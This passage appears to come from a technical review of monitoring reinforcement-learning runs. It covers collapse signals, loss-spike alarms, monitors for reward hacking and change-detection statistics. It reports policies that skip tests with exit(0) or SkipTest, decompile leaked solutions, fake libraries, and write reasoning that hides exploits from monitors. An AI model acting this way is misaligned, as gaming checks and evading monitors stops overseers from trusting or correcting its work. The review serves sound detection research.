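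1. At first, the reward rose while the likelihood of correct rollouts hardly changed.
2. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell slowly. The reward was still rising and the gradient norm was stable.
3. After about step 120, the likelihood fell sharply, the gradient norm surged and the run eventually collapsed. The reward had begun to decline before the final explosion.

The cause is how GRPO spreads credit over a rollout. Rollouts that end in a wrong answer often begin with a good search. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of them had found the same documents as a correct rollout. In a group of two correct and six wrong rollouts that all start with the same search, the formula in the first section gives each correct rollout an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. These cancel over the group, so the good search gets no credit. Unlikely tokens in the wrong rollouts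 also produce large gradients, and because the model represents correct and wrong rollouts similarly, those gradients can lower the probability of the correct ones too. The policy becomes less confident, its next rollouts contain more unlikely tokens, and the fall accelerates.

To measure this directly, Deng, Li and colleagues took the first 50 training questions and kept those with both correct and wrong rollouts. For each question, they made one update from the same starting weights and computed

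Δ = average of [log π_after(*y*) − log π_before(*y*)] over correct rollouts *y*

A working update should make Δ positive, but between steps 120 and 140, Δ was negative for more than half of the questions. One can run the same test during ordinary training by rescoring a batch's correct rollouts after its update. This test needs no outside reference, though if the batch is mixed, the result will also reflect interference between prompts.

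An alarm triggered by the slow decline at step 60 would have fired about 60 steps before the turn. The decline is harder to recognise during training than in hindsight, because a policy that finds more ways to word a correct answer also assigns less probability to each. The experiments don't establish how often healthy runs show a similar decline. Response length and the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant throughout, so a length alarm would not have fired.

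Entropy gave some of the same information. The average of −log π over all of the policy's rollouts estimates its entropy, so when likelihood falls across all rollouts, entropy rises. In these runs entropy rose slowly before it shot up, so an alarm that only checks for low entropy would have missed the failure.

### Spikes and rollbacks in pre-training

The largest published counts of spikes come from *pre-training*, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed collection. Reinforcement learning plays no part in that stage, so the counts are useful mainly as examples of alarm design. In *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team scored each step's training loss (its prediction error) as

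z = (loss − rolling median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the rolling median. The factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when losses are normally distributed. Medians keep one huge loss from shifting the baseline that should expose it. A step counts as a spike if z exceeds 5. If the losses were independent and normal, that would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million steps.

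*K2-Horizon* uses the same score to count spikes after the fact. In its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89 scored about 15. That spike lasted one step and training continued unharmed. The live monitor restarts the run only if ten consecutive losses all exceed 0.97 and the highest exceeds 1.2, so it ignores spikes this brief. *K2-V2* used the same two-part rule, because wide spikes sometimes damaged later test results and narrow ones mostly corrected themselves.

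The 375-billion-parameter model had 376 spike episodes, 222 of them on stretches of training that the team later discarded. The team usually responded by restarting from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. It went further back 40 times, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a spike. The number of spikes was a poor predictor of how much intervention a run needed. The 3.7-billion-parameter model had 226 episodes and 1 rollback, while the 32-billion-parameter model had 105 episodes and 13 rollbacks.

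The nearest checkpoint was not always far enough back. In one case the loss rose twentyfold near step 199,555, from roughly 0.9 to 18, and the monitor restarted the run from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again at almost the same point. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past the spike. Another spike soon followed near step 200,520, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times until the team went back to step 200,000. The monitor deliberately has no limit on repeated restarts, so that an engineer notices them and decides how far back to go. In reinforcement learning, even going back further may fail. Dong and colleagues found that earlier checkpoints and different data did not prevent their collapses, presumably because the update was still biased.

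*K2-Horizon* also tested whether the gradient norm warns of a spike by modelling the chance that one would begin, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. Only the norm in the last ten steps gave a clear signal. Each standard deviation increase in its logarithm multiplied the odds of a spike by 1.9 in the first phase of training and 1.8 in the second. The norm 11 to 100 steps earlier added nothing measurable. The first phase had 267 spike episodes in at least 210,000 steps, so one began on fewer than one step in 780. A one standard deviation increase raises that to about one in 410, which is far too weak for an alarm. The team also suspects that the late rise is part of the spike itself.

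*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), another pre-training report, describes skipping the update during a spike and putting its data back into later batches. An online run would have to put back only the prompts and sample again, because the old rollouts would be out of date by then. The loss is also less useful in GRPO than in pre-training. Advantages in a group sum to zero, so with equal weight on each rollout and no KL penalty, the loss starts every batch at zero, however good or bad the policy is. The standardised score would have to use another signal, such as the gradient norm or the mismatch.

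### How much warning to expect

Verma makes the boldest claim, that most failing runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. His five indicators are entropy, the reward and its spread, KL divergence from the reference policy, gradient norm, and the share of outputs with format errors. He suggests acting when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps or when KL divergence exceeds about 0.5.

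His own list of failures shows that the range can't apply to every failure. Entropy collapse, which he places at steps 20 to 50, happens too early for a 100-step warning. A clipping limit meant for a different algorithm produces invalid numbers on the first step, before any warning is possible. The range best fits what he calls late collapse, in which a run looks stable for about 80 steps while entropy slowly falls under a constant learning rate, then fails between steps 80 and 200. Even then, waiting ten steps for confirmation would use up a third of a 30-step warning. All of this comes from his own small runs, and he doesn't count false alarms. The indicators are sensible to plot, but the lead time is only a working guess.

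| Signal | Lead time | Setting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch over single tokens | Before entropy and gradient norm, by an unstated number of steps | Reinforcement learning, 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, deliberate distortion | Moderate for the order, weak for timing |
| Mismatch over whole responses | None before accuracy fell near step 300 | Reinforcement learning, 4-billion-parameter dense model | Weak: one detailed case |
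| Jump in response length | About 200 steps | Same dense model | Weak: absent from the search-agent collapse |
| Falling likelihood of correct rollouts | Up to about 60 steps before the turn near step 120 | Reinforcement learning, search agents | Moderate for the pattern, no false positive rate |
| Gradient norm | None during the slow decline | Same search agents | Moderate |
| Gradient norm | At most ten steps | Pre-training, 375-billion-parameter model | Strong there, untested in reinforcement learning |
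| Verma's five indicators | 30 to 100 steps claimed | Reinforcement learning on one or a few GPUs | Weak: one practitioner |

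## Reading the model's attempts with automated monitors

A jump in response length at step 100 could mean that the policy is reasoning more carefully, padding its answers or writing code that skips the tests. Statistics can show that something has changed, but identifying an exploit nearly always requires reading rollouts. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same kinds of problems with and without a loophole. KL divergence and the length of the written reasoning changed in much the same way in both cases, so neither curve could have been used to identify the model that was copying answers from the prompt.

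People can catch a common exploit by reading a small sample of rollouts. If half of all rollouts use it, ten picked at random will almost certainly include one. If only one in a hundred does, a person has to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Nobody can read that many rollouts again and again over hundreds of training steps, so software has to do most of the reading.

### Types of monitor

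The monitor that takes the least compute is a fixed rule, such as a search for solutions that define their own run_tests(). Hidden tests detect a wider range of exploits because they catch any that leave the program wrong, including ones nobody anticipated, but programs with ordinary bugs fail them too.

A second language model can read the rollout and compare it with a written description of cheating. This requires no labelled examples and can flag exploits that nobody listed in advance. Many policies generate written reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Giving the monitor that text helps when the chain of thought includes a plan that would be hard to infer from the code alone.

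A probe takes very little compute to run, because the policy already computes the activations as it generates text, but someone has to label rollouts to train it. It also returns only a score, so a person still has to read the flagged rollout to find out what happened.

| Monitor | What it needs | Extra work per rollout | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A known exploit | Almost none | Any exploit without a rule |
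| Hidden tests | Tests that the policy can't reach | One more execution | Exploits that also defeat the hidden tests |
| Language model, outputs only | A written description of cheating | Reading the whole output | Exploits that look like ordinary code |
| Language model, outputs and reasoning | The same, plus readable reasoning | Reading a longer text | Disguised exploits that the reasoning never mentions |
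| Probe | Labelled rollouts and access to activations | Milliseconds | Behaviour unlike the labelled examples |

If each rollout is 10,000 tokens long, a language model that reads every rollout would process about a billion tokens over 400 steps of 256 rollouts. A developer could instead run the monitors that need little compute on every rollout, and send the language model only the rollouts they flag plus a random sample. The random sample matters because the language model would otherwise never see an exploit that all the other monitors miss.

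### Baker and colleagues' monitor at OpenAI

The founding study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, OpenAI, March 2025), monitored what was then the company's most advanced reasoning model during training. The policy had to add features to code repositories so that all the unit tests passed. GPT-4o, a weaker programmer than the policy, read the rollouts with a prompt to check whether the policy had edited or skipped the tests, made them pass without the required functionality, or hard-coded part of the program to pass.

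During the run, the policy discovered two exploits that worked in nearly every environment. One called exit(0), which ended the program before all the tests had run. The other raised an exception called SkipTest, which made the testing software skip the tests. Both leave recognisable text in the code, so once the researchers knew about them, a simple text search could find past cases. They used that search to score the monitors:

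| Monitor | Recall, exit(0) | Recall, SkipTest | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning as well | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning as well | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

The precision figures are probably too low. The monitors looked for any kind of cheating, but the text search detected only two kinds, so correct flags for any other kind counted as false positives. GPT-4o-mini often failed to return a label, so its poor recall may be due more to trouble with long prompts than to an inability to recognise cheating.

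The 95% recall applies only to two known exploits that could be found by searching. No similar check exists for rarer exploits, where an automated reader is most useful. The monitor did find a good variety of these. In one case, the policy decompiled a reference solution left in the environment by mistake. In another, it wrote a fake local copy of the pandas data library and replaced or deleted 19 other files until the tests passed. The researchers had found few exploits that the monitor missed, but they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

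The monitor gave little extra warning of the widespread exploits. It detected exit(0) at the same time as researchers did. It detected SkipTest first, though Baker and colleagues doubted that people would have taken much longer to find it.

In both published misses, GPT-4o mentioned the suspicious code in its report but excused it. In one, the policy had also implemented some of the required functionality, and GPT-4o judged the whole solution acceptable. In the other, GPT-4o concluded that the policy had skipped only optional features. The researchers used the first prompt they tried, so a stricter prompt might fix such errors, as might a majority vote over several readings.

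Training the policy against a monitor of its reasoning made that reasoning less informative, and Wong and colleagues later saw policies learn to evade probes and language-model judges too. Baker and colleagues also worried that repairing only the loopholes the monitor finds would create a weaker pressure of the same kind, because the policy could still earn reward from the ones the monitor misses. They had no evidence that this was happening.

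### When the reasoning omits the exploit

Reasoning can be uninformative even if nobody trains against a monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Nano, on three flawed rewards that scored only the final output:

- The prompt set a word limit, and the reward paid for exceeding it.
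- The policy compared two answers that people had rated equally, and the reward favoured the one written by a Gemini model.
- The policy wrote code, and the reward paid for passing some of the tests but not all of them.

By the end of training, 87% of outputs were hacks on average, but a recent monitor, gpt-5.6-luna, flagged only 18% of them. On the first task, policies wrote up to three times the permitted number of words while their reasoning was about how to stay within the limit. On the coding task, the reasoning in some runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

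Replacing the older gpt-4.1-mini monitor with the stronger gpt-5.6-luna raised the average score by only about 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale. It did not improve the score on the comparison task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer.

The monitor in this experiment received the task and the reasoning but not the final output. A word counter run on the output would have caught every violation of the word limit. The 18% therefore measures how much the reasoning reveals. A monitor that also read the outputs would presumably have done better.

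The type of exploit probably explains much of the difference from OpenAI's result. Getting out of a test environment takes some planning, which the policy does in its written reasoning, whereas writing a longer answer is a habit that needs no plan. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found a similar split when they planted hints to the answers in mathematics problems. A monitor with 72 billion parameters could catch a policy that had to do several steps of arithmetic to use the hint, but did badly when the hint gave the answer directly.

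Yan and Hewitt also found a way to learn about the exploit without relying on the policy's reasoning. The procedure reads the rewards next to the outputs:

1. Every ten steps, sample a group of answers to each of 50 held-out prompts and store them with their rewards.
2. Pick the five prompts whose rewards varied most.
3. Give those answers and rewards to a language model and ask for eight guesses at what the reward favours.
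4. Put each guess in the starting model's prompt, and keep the one that raises its reward the most.

On the comparison task, this correctly identified that the reward favoured Gemini's answer whatever its quality. They ran the procedure after training had finished, but a developer could presumably try it on the first hundred steps of a run. It needs answers with both high and low rewards, so it can't find an exploit that the policy hasn't yet tried. They then used the descriptions to retrain the policies. The share of hacks flagged rose to 85%, but the monitor also began to flag correctly trained models, especially on the comparison task.

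### Other measurements of how much reasoning reveals

OpenAI later built a broader set of tests, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). The main score is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor with 90% recall and a 15% false positive rate would score 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, and one that flags half of all cases at random would score 0.25. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) reports that frontier models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 overall on the OpenAI tests. Yan and Hewitt's policies averaged 0.13 on a slightly adjusted version, lower than flagging half of all cases at random, because the monitor flagged so few cases.

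Duzan and Cooper Stickland's own results suggest that the score depends heavily on how a test induces the bad behaviour. They inserted an irrelevant remark into a prompt, such as a complaint about how one airline treats its workers, and selected the cases in which it changed the model's choice. A monitor based on GPT-5, told exactly what to look for, then read the model's reasoning. On everyday choices, it detected the remark's influence in only 16% of cases. When the prompt instead ordered the model to act on the remark and hide that it was doing so, detection rose to 62%, because the models tended to repeat the order in their reasoning. A model that learns an exploit in training receives no such order, so tests that tell a model to hide something may well overstate how much its reasoning would reveal about a learned exploit.

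The result varied a lot by task. When the remark was about a software library and the model had to write code, the monitor detected the remark's influence 93% of the time if the model had not been told to hide it.

In an appendix, they ran this coding test on checkpoints that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. For OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, detection fell during reinforcement learning:

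| Training step | Choices changed by the remark | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 75% |
| 20 | 28% | 75% |
| 100 | 28% | 42% |
| 480 | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 33% |
| 1,200 | 22% | 25% |

The samples are small. The full test has eight coding tasks and eleven remarks, so with one run of each pairing, the last row covers at most 19 changed choices. The monitor detected about five of them. The remarks also lost about half their effect during training, and the ones that still worked at the end may have been harder to detect all along. If so, the reasoning may not have become less informative.

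Detection for gpt-oss-120b stayed between 88% and 94% over 400 steps, so the decline may be specific to OLMo or to that training run. Because the monitor was checking for the influence of a remark, the table isn't direct evidence about recall on reward hacks. It is still a reason to repeat such a test at several checkpoints instead of relying on a result from the starting model.

### TRACE

If the reasoning can't be trusted, one can still test whether the policy needed it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, call their method TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It relies on exploits usually being easier than the task. A policy that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost immediately, however much reasoning it writes first. The method has four steps:

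1. Cut the policy's reasoning off after a given share of its length.
2. Add a marker that ends the reasoning and make the policy answer at once.
3. Sample several answers (five, for mathematics) and average their proxy rewards.
4. Repeat at other lengths, plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve.

Suppose one rollout solves a problem honestly and another copies the answer, with these average rewards:

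| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest rollout | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Copied answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives four strips, each 0.25 wide. The area of each strip is its width times the average of its two heights. The total area is 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.8) = 0.325 for the honest answer and 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.9 + 1 + 1) = 0.875 for the copied one. TRACE flags a rollout if its area exceeds the starting policy's average. If that average were 0.45, TRACE would flag only the copied answer.

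The researchers planted two loopholes in the mathematics tasks. In one, the prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number, and in the other, the checker accepted any negative number. For coding, either the prompt contained a solution or the reward accepted any program with the word "else" in it. Compared with monitors that read the model's reasoning, TRACE's gains in F1 score were over 65% in mathematics, against a monitor with 72 billion parameters, and over 30% in coding, against one with 32 billion.

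Another test gave one hacking policy some prompts with a leaked answer and some without. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while the reasoning monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so a current model would probably narrow the gap somewhat, but it may not close it, given how little Yan and Hewitt gained from a stronger monitor.

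TRACE can also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers trained a policy on a mixture of problems, some with leaked answers, and sorted its rollouts into two clusters by TRACE score. A language model compared the clusters and identified that the problem numbers revealed the answers. Clusters based on the reasoning monitor's labels did not lead to this finding.

The main risk of false alarms comes from problems that the policy has learned to solve easily. If a well-trained policy answers correctly four times out of five with no reasoning, and every time after a quarter of its reasoning, the area is 0.975, higher than for the copied answer. Ordinary progress could therefore push many honest rollouts above a threshold measured before training. The researchers suggest correcting for this by comparing the current and starting policies on clean problems, but did not test the idea. A starting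 policy that already exploits some prompts raises the threshold, which hides later exploits.

TRACE also requires the model to write some reasoning that can be cut short. One small model learned to insert "else" and write no reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out. An exploit that takes work, like finding and decompiling a leftover file, might not earn any reward when the reasoning is cut early, so TRACE could miss it. A reasoning monitor has its best chance of catching that kind of exploit, so the two methods complement each other.

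Cutting each rollout at five points and sampling five short answers at each point produces 25 answers per rollout, or 6,400 for a step of 256 rollouts, and a program must score them all. This is practical for a sample of rollouts but takes a lot of compute for a whole run.

### Probes and failed attempts

A probe avoids most of this cost. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, which is unrelated to TRACE despite the name, collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B. One version of their probe works like this:

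1. Take the activations at two layers for every token that the policy writes.
2. Turn each token's activations into one number with a learned weighted sum.
3. Average the eight highest numbers to score the rollout.

The probe can score an attempt before the policy has finished writing it, because the score depends only on the text written so far. The most accurate version combines several such scores with simple features of the final code and tests, and adds 8 milliseconds. It separated hacks from harmless attempts at the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.997.

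Detectors were much better at recognising attempted hacks when their training labels included failed attempts. If a policy deletes a failing test but another test still fails, the attempt earns no reward, so a label based on successful exploits marks it as harmless. On problems where the policy could edit the tests, detectors trained on such labels ranked attempted hacks with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65, in some cases far worse than guessing. Detectors trained to recognise any attempt reached 0.96 to 0.998. Failed attempts can also give early warning. In Wu and Tang's runs, failed attempts to rewrite the tests appeared about 25 steps before the exploit began to earn reward, and a probe trained only on successes could have missed them.

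The 0.997 figure may overstate how well the method works, because 98% of the hacks on problems with editable tests changed the test file. Comparing that file before and after each attempt would catch almost all of them, though it would also flag harmless edits. Labelling also required GPT-5.4 to judge 136,900 attempts one by one.

A probe doesn't transfer to another model. Baker and colleagues point out that a word means much the same in the reasoning of different models, whereas the meaning of an activation depends on the training run. A developer therefore has to build a new probe for each model, and that probe may still stop working once training changes the policy, as the padded biographies in the first section showed.

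### Detection rates on test sets

The published figures are hard to compare because the researchers report different measures and the share of hacks in the test sets varies widely. The false positive rate for Akter and colleagues comes from the counts given earlier.

| Monitor | Test set | Share of hacks | Recall | False positive rate | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with reasoning, Baker and colleagues | Rollouts from a live training run | Changed during the run | 95% | – | Precision 77% |
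| gpt-5.6-luna, reasoning only, Yan and Hewitt | Outputs of nine trained model-task pairs | 87% | 18% | – | Average score 0.13 |
| Stress test and other detectors, Akter and colleagues | 1,200 labelled answers | 17% | 75% | 6% | Precision 72% |
| Language model, transcript only, *BenchShield* (2026) | 80 agent transcripts | 50% | 35% | 62.5% | Accuracy 36% |
| GPT-5.2, Deshpande and colleagues | 517 synthetic coding transcripts | 52% | – | – | Macro F1 45% singly, 63% in groups |
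| Probe and code features, Jiang and colleagues | 40,552 coding attempts | 20% | – | – | AUROC 0.997 |

Calculating a monitor's false positive rate from its precision and recall requires knowing what share of rollouts are hacks. With 95% recall and 77% precision, the false positive rate would be about 3% if a tenth of rollouts were hacks, but about 28% if half were. In OpenAI's run, the share rose as each exploit spread and dropped when someone repaired the environment, so no single conversion holds for the whole run.

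In the *BenchShield* test, the language model flagged harmless runs more often than hacked ones. This is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model's criteria differed from those behind the labels. The model had the task, the transcript and the outcome, but no record of where the reward came from or of events on the computer outside the agent's view. The final labels also drew on the grader's source code, which shows whether a suspicious edit could have affected the score. Most developers will have this code and can easily add it to a monitor's prompt.

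*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) covers 54 types of exploit in transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote and software engineers checked. GPT-5.2 scored highest, with 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it judged them in groups. The paper defines its measure as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for harmless transcripts, though it also calls the 63% the share of hacks detected. Flipping a coin would score about 50% on this mixture of hacks and harmless transcripts, so the best model did no better than chance on single transcripts.

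GRPO already produces groups of rollouts on the same prompt, so a developer could give a monitor several of them at once. This would probably help most early in a run. Models in this benchmark detected hacks more easily when most of the group was harmless, and once most rollouts use an exploit, few harmless ones remain for comparison.

Recall also depends on which tasks the policy exploits. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared how often monitors caught hacks by gpt-oss-20b and by versions of the model that had been through character training, which aims to instil chosen values or rules. The rates differed on a set of repository-repair tasks, but the gap mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model had hacked. Recall might likewise fall between two checkpoints only because the policy has started to exploit tasks that are harder to judge. Measuring recall on the same tasks at both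 checkpoints would distinguish this from a real loss of information in the rollouts.

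## Setting alarm thresholds and estimating what is missed

Even when a monitor's recall and false positive rate are known, the number of rollouts it flags at each step varies by chance. The developer should decide before the run which counts will interrupt it, because after a few hundred steps a worried person can find a suspicious stretch in almost any noisy curve.

Take a run with 256 rollouts per step and a monitor with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%. At first, 1% of rollouts are hacks. Then the share jumps to 5% and stays there. The run is hypothetical, so every figure derived from it is a calculation and not a measurement. The expected number of flags per step is

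before: 256 × (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 14.5

after: 256 × (0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 21.1

Before the rise, 5.65% of rollouts get a flag. If rollouts are independent, the standard deviation of the number of flags in 256 rollouts is √(256 × 0.0565 × 0.9435), or about 3.7. Hacking is now five times as common, but the count is only 1.8 standard deviations higher, so a step without any rise in hacking will sometimes exceed 21 flags by chance.

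### Three alarm rules

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm whenever a step has 26 flags or more. A standardised score expresses the same idea in units of normal variation:

z = (flags − expected flags) / standard deviation

With a fixed baseline, a threshold on the raw signal and a threshold on its z-score are interchangeable. The z-score is convenient because one rule, such as z > 3, can cover signals with different units.

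Both rules test each step separately, so evidence does not accumulate across steps. A rule that requires five standard deviations, like the one the K2 Team used for loss spikes, needs 33 flags in a single step. After hacking rises to 5%, each step has about a 0.7% chance of reaching 33 flags, so the alarm would take 136 steps on average. There is almost an even chance that 100 steps would pass without an alarm.

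CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence from successive steps. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, trace it to a 1954 method for factory quality control. Applied to the standardised score, it is

C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − K)

with an alarm when C exceeds a limit H. The allowance K is subtracted at every step, so ordinary variation tends to pull the sum back to zero, while a lasting rise pushes it up. A university lecture, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), gives the standard choice for K, which is half the shift one wants to detect. For a given false-alarm rate, this detects a shift of that size soonest. Here the shift is 1.8, so K is 0.9.

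With H set to 5, a plausible series of counts after the rise would give:

| Step | Flags | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1.23 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 22 | 2.04 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.69 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 25 | 2.85 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 21 | 1.77 | 4.08 |
| 6 | 24 | 2.58 | 5.76 |

The alarm comes at step 6, although no single step reached even three standard deviations.

### False alarms against delay

Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use an approximation by David Siegmund for the average number of steps before a CUSUM alarm. With δ for the true shift, Δ = δ − K and b = H + 1.166, it is

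average steps = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

After the rise, Δ is 0.9 and the formula gives a delay of 6.2 steps. In a healthy run, δ is zero, Δ is −0.9, and the formula gives an average of about 41,000 steps between false alarms.

The formula assumes that the counts are normally distributed, but counts of fairly rare events have more unusually high values than unusually low ones. Under the five-deviation rule, false alarms therefore come about once in 100,000 steps instead of once in 3.5 million. For CUSUM, the 2K in the exponent is the value of θ at which e^(θ(z − K)) averages 1 over healthy steps. That value is 1.8 for a normal z and about 1.58 for these counts, which cuts the interval between false alarms to roughly 12,000 steps.

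| Rule | Average delay | False-alarm interval, normal | False-alarm interval, allowing for skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 deviations (26 flags) | 6 steps | 740 steps | 330 steps |
| 5 deviations (33 flags) | 136 steps | 3.5 million steps | 100,000 steps |
| CUSUM, limit 4 | 5 steps | 6,700 steps | 2,500 steps |
| CUSUM, limit 5 | 6 steps | 41,000 steps | 12,000 steps |
| CUSUM, limit 6 | 7 steps | 247,000 steps | 59,000 steps |

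CUSUM with a limit of 5 detects problems about as fast as the three-deviation rule and gives far fewer false alarms. In a healthy run of 400 steps, the three-deviation rule would probably go off at least once, while CUSUM would do so about 3% of the time. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, while the detection delay grows only about linearly. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 delays detection by about one training step, in which some 13 more hacked rollouts enter the update. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how disruptive it is to pause a run for a false alarm.

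CUSUM does much better here because the rise is small and lasting. If the hacking share instead climbed by 2.5 percentage points per step, roughly as fast as the planted word spread in Prime Intellect's experiments, CUSUM would raise an alarm at about the fourth step and the five-deviation rule only about one step later. CUSUM can also be slow when the shift is smaller than expected. If hacking rises to only 3%, the shift roughly equals the allowance, and Siegmund's approximation of the delay becomes *b*², or 38 steps. It is sensible to run both a CUSUM for small rises and a high fixed threshold for sudden ones.

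The monitor's own threshold also affects the alarm. Wong and colleagues set their probe to a 5% false positive rate on validation data. Their language-model judge gave whole-number scores, which left them only a few possible thresholds. A stricter setting may be better for an alarm. If it cut the false positive rate to 1% and recall to 50%, hacks would raise the expected number of flags from 3.8 to 8.8, an increase of 2.6 standard deviations instead of 1.8. But the monitor would miss many more individual hacks, so the best alarm setting may be poor for screening.

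Reading flagged rollouts is a quick way to check an alarm. Hacks make up about 12% of flagged rollouts before the rise (1.8 of 14.5) and about 42% after it (9.0 of 21.1). A batch of 20 would therefore contain two or three hacks before the rise and eight or nine after it.

### Rollouts and steps that resemble each other

The intervals in the table are still too long, because real rollouts aren't independent. With 16 rollouts on each of 16 prompts, false positives are likely to cluster. If the correct solution to a problem looks suspicious, the monitor may flag most of the rollouts on that prompt. A correlation of 0.1 between rollouts on the same prompt multiplies the variance by 1 + 15 × 0.1, or 2.5, which raises the standard deviation from 3.7 to 5.8. A CUSUM designed for a standard deviation of 3.7 would then give a false alarm about every 200 steps.

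The remedy is to measure the standard deviation from the counts of many healthy steps instead of calculating it from the flag rate. The same rise would then be only 1.1 standard deviations, and CUSUM with an allowance of half that would take about nine steps to detect it.

Counts at neighbouring steps may also be correlated, since the policy changes little in one update and a harmless quirk can last for dozens of steps. If the correlation between one step's count and the next is 0.3, and fades with distance, high counts will tend to come in runs, which CUSUM is designed to detect. With a limit of 5, the interval between false alarms would then fall from tens of thousands of steps to several hundred.

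Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran into a similar problem with real reward streams. They trained two agents in a small game, one describing a target and the other moving to it, and changed the reward at episode 20,000. Their detectors used a statistical test to compare the last ten values with earlier ones:

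| Input to the test | Delay after the change | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | Detected in 1 of 3 runs, after 18,424 episodes | 0 |
| Average of the last 8 rewards | 104 episodes | 298 |
| Changes in that average | 251 episodes | 11 |

The smoothed version raised an alarm about every 67 episodes when nothing had changed, so it would soon have raised one after any date. Its short delay is therefore weak evidence that it detects changes fastest. Smoothing probably caused most of these alarms, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight rewards and the test treats them as independent. The agents were also still learning during this period, so some of the alarms may have been responses to ordinary progress. Even the compromise gave about eleven false alarms for one real change, and its delay is very uncertain because there were only three runs.

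### Tests that allow constant checking

When nothing has changed, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, provided it is run once on an amount of data chosen beforehand. A dashboard repeats the test at every step, which makes a false alarm more likely. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this effect on streams of scores from an AI judge. A test repeated after every observation gave a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In the streams with a real change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

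An *anytime-valid* test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below a chosen limit, α, no matter how often someone checks it. Such tests are usually built as a betting game. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets at every step that the flag rate has risen, at odds that give no expected gain if it hasn't. If the rate hasn't risen, the gambler's wealth, called an *e-process*, may still grow by luck, but the chance that it *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set to go off at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, even if the run has no planned end.

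In the flag example, one valid bet multiplies the wealth by

flags / 14.5

at each step. A healthy step has an average multiplier of 1, and a step with 21 flags has one of 1.45. The wealth remains valid if flags cluster by prompt or have a skewed distribution, since the argument uses only the average. But the bet does assume that the expected count is never above 14.5, whatever happened at earlier steps. A quirk that raises the count for 30 steps would violate this assumption. Li leaves some slack for errors in the baseline by testing whether scores have fallen clearly below it, and a developer could similarly put 16 in place of 14.5.

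A single bet from the start of the run has a practical weakness. Even in a healthy run, the wealth tends to shrink slowly, because losses outweigh equal gains in a product. After 100 healthy steps, it would typically be about 0.04, and the gambler would have to win all of that back before an alarm was possible. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet at every step. Their CUSUM-style version is

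M(t) = (flags / 14.5) × max(M(t−1), 1)

so the wealth is always at least 1 before the next bet. An alarm at 1/α now guarantees an average of at least 1/α steps before a false alarm. It no longer limits the chance of ever having one. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods with the stricter guarantee often pay for it with a longer delay.

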